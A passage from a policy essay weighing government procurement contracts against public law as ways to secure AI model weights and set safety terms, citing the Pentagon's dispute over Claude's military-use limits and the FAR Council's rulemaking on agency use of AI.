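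Weight security is an especially good subject for a contract because a developer can't easily protect its original weights for only one customer. If the Pentagon pays a developer to move them into a more secure facility, every other customer benefits. The government would also learn what the protection costs and which tests work before Congress made them compulsory for all developers.

However, procurement rules work only on companies that want to sell to the government. A developer could decide that federal revenue didn't justify the expense of complying, or a foreign developer could release a powerful model without ever bidding for an American contract. Contracts also do little for those who aren't party to them. Neither Hugging Face nor Australia's Medicare had an agreement that entitled it to a warning about OpenAI's agents.

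A buyer can also push for a less restricted model, as the Pentagon did with Claude. The dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use affected people who had no part in the negotiation. Congress could settle such a question in public, and a court could enforce its decision against both the company and the department.

Procurement officials haven't finished writing rules for their own use of AI either. In October, Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reported that no federal acquisition rule governed agencies' use of AI to evaluate bids. The FAR Council, which writes the main procurement regulation, could at least give agencies a common rule through a public process.

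Public law has its own weaknesses. A $1 million fine is 0.005% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, and the state laws let developers set their own security targets. The FRONTIER Act would fix much of this, but it may not pass. Agencies therefore have good reason to demand stronger protection for model weights now, provided they publish the terms and apply them to every comparable supplier. But a contract is a poor way to decide how safe a model must be for people who never bought it, because the buyer can waive the term without asking those people.
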